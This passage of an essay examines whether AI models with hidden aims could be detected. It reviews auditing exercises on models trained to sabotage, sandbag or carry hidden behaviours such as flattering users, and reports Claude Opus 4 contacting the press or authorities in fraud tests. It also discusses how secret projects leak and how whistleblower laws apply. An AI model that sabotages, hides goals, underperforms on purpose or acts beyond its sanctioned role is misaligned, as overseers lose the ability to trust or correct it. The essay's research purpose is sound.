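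The institute concluded that the most promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get (AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*).

Auditors at Anthropic did better in January 2026, when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the company's usual checks on three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Samuel Bowman, who helps run these checks on real models, worked with an AI auditor and identified all five correctly within two hours. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic".

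On its own, the AI auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage. But its overall reports on the other two saboteurs left the sabotage out, because the evidence was mixed in with thousands of less serious oddities. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The FBI had likewise failed to connect its separate warnings about Robert Hanssen.

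The largest exercise so far complicates the case for access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model many times and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best additional tool. That tool needed no access to the model's inner workings, and the tools that had such access performed less well. But none of the tools gave the investigator the training data, which the successful teams in the first exercise had, so the kind of access may matter more than the amount.

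| Exercise | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, March 2025 | One with a hidden aim | Three of four teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues, December 2025 | Two bad, three harmless | One of five right, then two |
| Treutlein and colleagues, January 2026 | Three bad, two harmless | Five of five right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, February 2026 | 56, all with a hidden behaviour | 35.5% to 58% of attempts succeeded |

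Repeating the same audit helps less than these averages suggest. If every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five attempts would find a hidden behaviour 89% of the time. But the investigator's success depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, it found a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16, and at that rate five attempts would work just 28% of the time. As with human reviewers, changing the method helped far more than repeating it. With a different tool, the investigator succeeded on that same model in 15 of 16 attempts.

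### Auditors who know there is something to find

In two of these exercises every model had something wrong with it, and in the other two about half did. Auditors in an exercise start with a warning that there is something to find, whereas real auditors don't know whether there is. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, some reviewers found the flaw only after such a warning, when they looked a second time.

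They also have less to fear from false alarms. Suppose that one released model in 200 had a hidden aim, and that an audit caught 90% of such models and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 23 would be real. After the first few investigations found nothing, a company with a release date to meet would be tempted to dismiss the next alarm. Taylor and colleagues' auditors wrongly flagged far more than 10% of the harmless models, though the other team had designed those models to mislead them.

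It is hard to say whether real hidden aims would be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added through brief extra training may be easier to detect than ones that develop gradually. Taylor and colleagues think their bad models may be harder to detect than ones that go wrong by accident, because people built them to fool evaluators. They consider building models this way a fair imitation of a malicious developer.

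The exercises also don't address who controls access. In all four, the organisers decided in advance what the auditors could see, whereas with a real model the developer usually decides. A company has good reason to open its records to auditors if one employee has planted something in the model. But if the company's leaders planted it, they can let outsiders only chat with the model and withhold the training data for plausible commercial reasons.

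### Thirty thousand people and one defector

When an AI developer's leaders are responsible for the malicious work, the people inside who could notice it are their own staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest counterexample to the common assumption that a large project can't stay secret because somebody will talk.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon began greatly expanding its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, which employed about 30,000 people. Thousands more worked for the armed forces and several ministries. The programme ran for about 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied much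 more detail. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme that year.

Outsiders had received a very strong clue ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the treaty provided no inspectors to settle the matter. Matthew Meselson, one of those scientists, later led the team that confirmed the airborne leak and published the proof in 1994. As with the memory errors in xz, people saw a real symptom and accepted an innocent explanation.

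If 30,000 people kept the secret for 16 years before one person exposed it, that is one exposure in 480,000 person-years, or about two in a million per person per year. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a similar rate, about four in a million, from other secrets that had eventually come out, including the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. At Grimes's rate, a secret project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.4% chance of exposure each year.

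These figures don't apply directly to an AI company. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, risked prison if they talked, and often knew only their own part of the work, whereas an engineer in San Francisco can easily call a journalist. If AI researchers were a hundred times as likely to talk, the project with 1,000 staff would have a 33% chance of exposure each year. A government that ran such a project under military secrecy would probably reduce that chance.

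Insiders who leak a secret project may also tell only a rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been informing Moscow for years by the time the American public learned of the project in August 1945.

### How visible is a large AI project?

AI projects are often physically larger than biological ones. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few manufacturers make. A site with 100,000 such chips can draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. People who live nearby notice sites this large. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was worried about air pollution, published thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis that showed at least 33 gas turbines running, although xAI had applied for permits for 15.

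Governments could use this visibility to check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways rival countries could do so. Three rely on security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The six approaches are largely independent, so adding one might catch violations that the others miss.

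But much of the technology for the system Baker and colleagues describe has yet to be built or tested, and the system assumes that countries have agreed to rules and to being checked. Without an agreement, outsiders can see that a data centre exists but have much more trouble telling what it is for. A data centre used to train a dangerous model may look the same from above as one used to train a harmless model. Western intelligence had the same difficulty with Soviet biological institutes, some of which did make vaccines.

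A site's size also becomes a less reliable sign as AI development requires less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 of the same chips in four years, at a site drawing little more than two megawatts. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to cover sites with thousands of advanced chips, more than this work would then need. If progress were faster, this would happen sooner.

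A secret project would still need an enormous site to overtake the leading companies, because those companies keep building bigger ones. But it could match their capabilities from four years earlier without a site that large. How much this matters depends on whether models with those older capabilities can already do serious harm, and on how much everyone else's defences have improved since then.

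### Who may speak up?

As chips and buildings become weaker clues, reports from employees matter more. Until recently, some AI companies discouraged their staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns openly. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were legal.

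California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses part of that complaint. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what has happened to the report.

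That monthly update is sensible, because people often keep quiet when they doubt that anyone will act on a report. The law's main weakness is that its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor while working on something else. An engineer at an AI company who found a hidden aim in the same way might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. Neither xAI's users nor whoever told Google about Ding would have needed these laws.

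The European Union's rules cover more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, but the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act only since 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act does not address.

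There is little public evidence yet of how much people use either system. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish annual anonymised summaries of the reports, starting in January 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that little is wrong, that staff are afraid to report, or that the few people who know about a problem are the ones causing it.

AI may also reduce the number of people who could speak up. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who want to do something illegitimate have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. If a project needed only 20 researchers instead of 1,000, its yearly chance of exposure would fall from 33% to less than 1%, even if AI staff were as likely to speak up as in the more hopeful calculation above.

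The AI systems that replace the researchers might raise the alarm instead. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had written to the press or the authorities in some tests that gave it evidence of serious fraud and access to email. Few companies would want this from a system that can misread evidence, and whoever runs a secret project could choose a model that doesn't do it.
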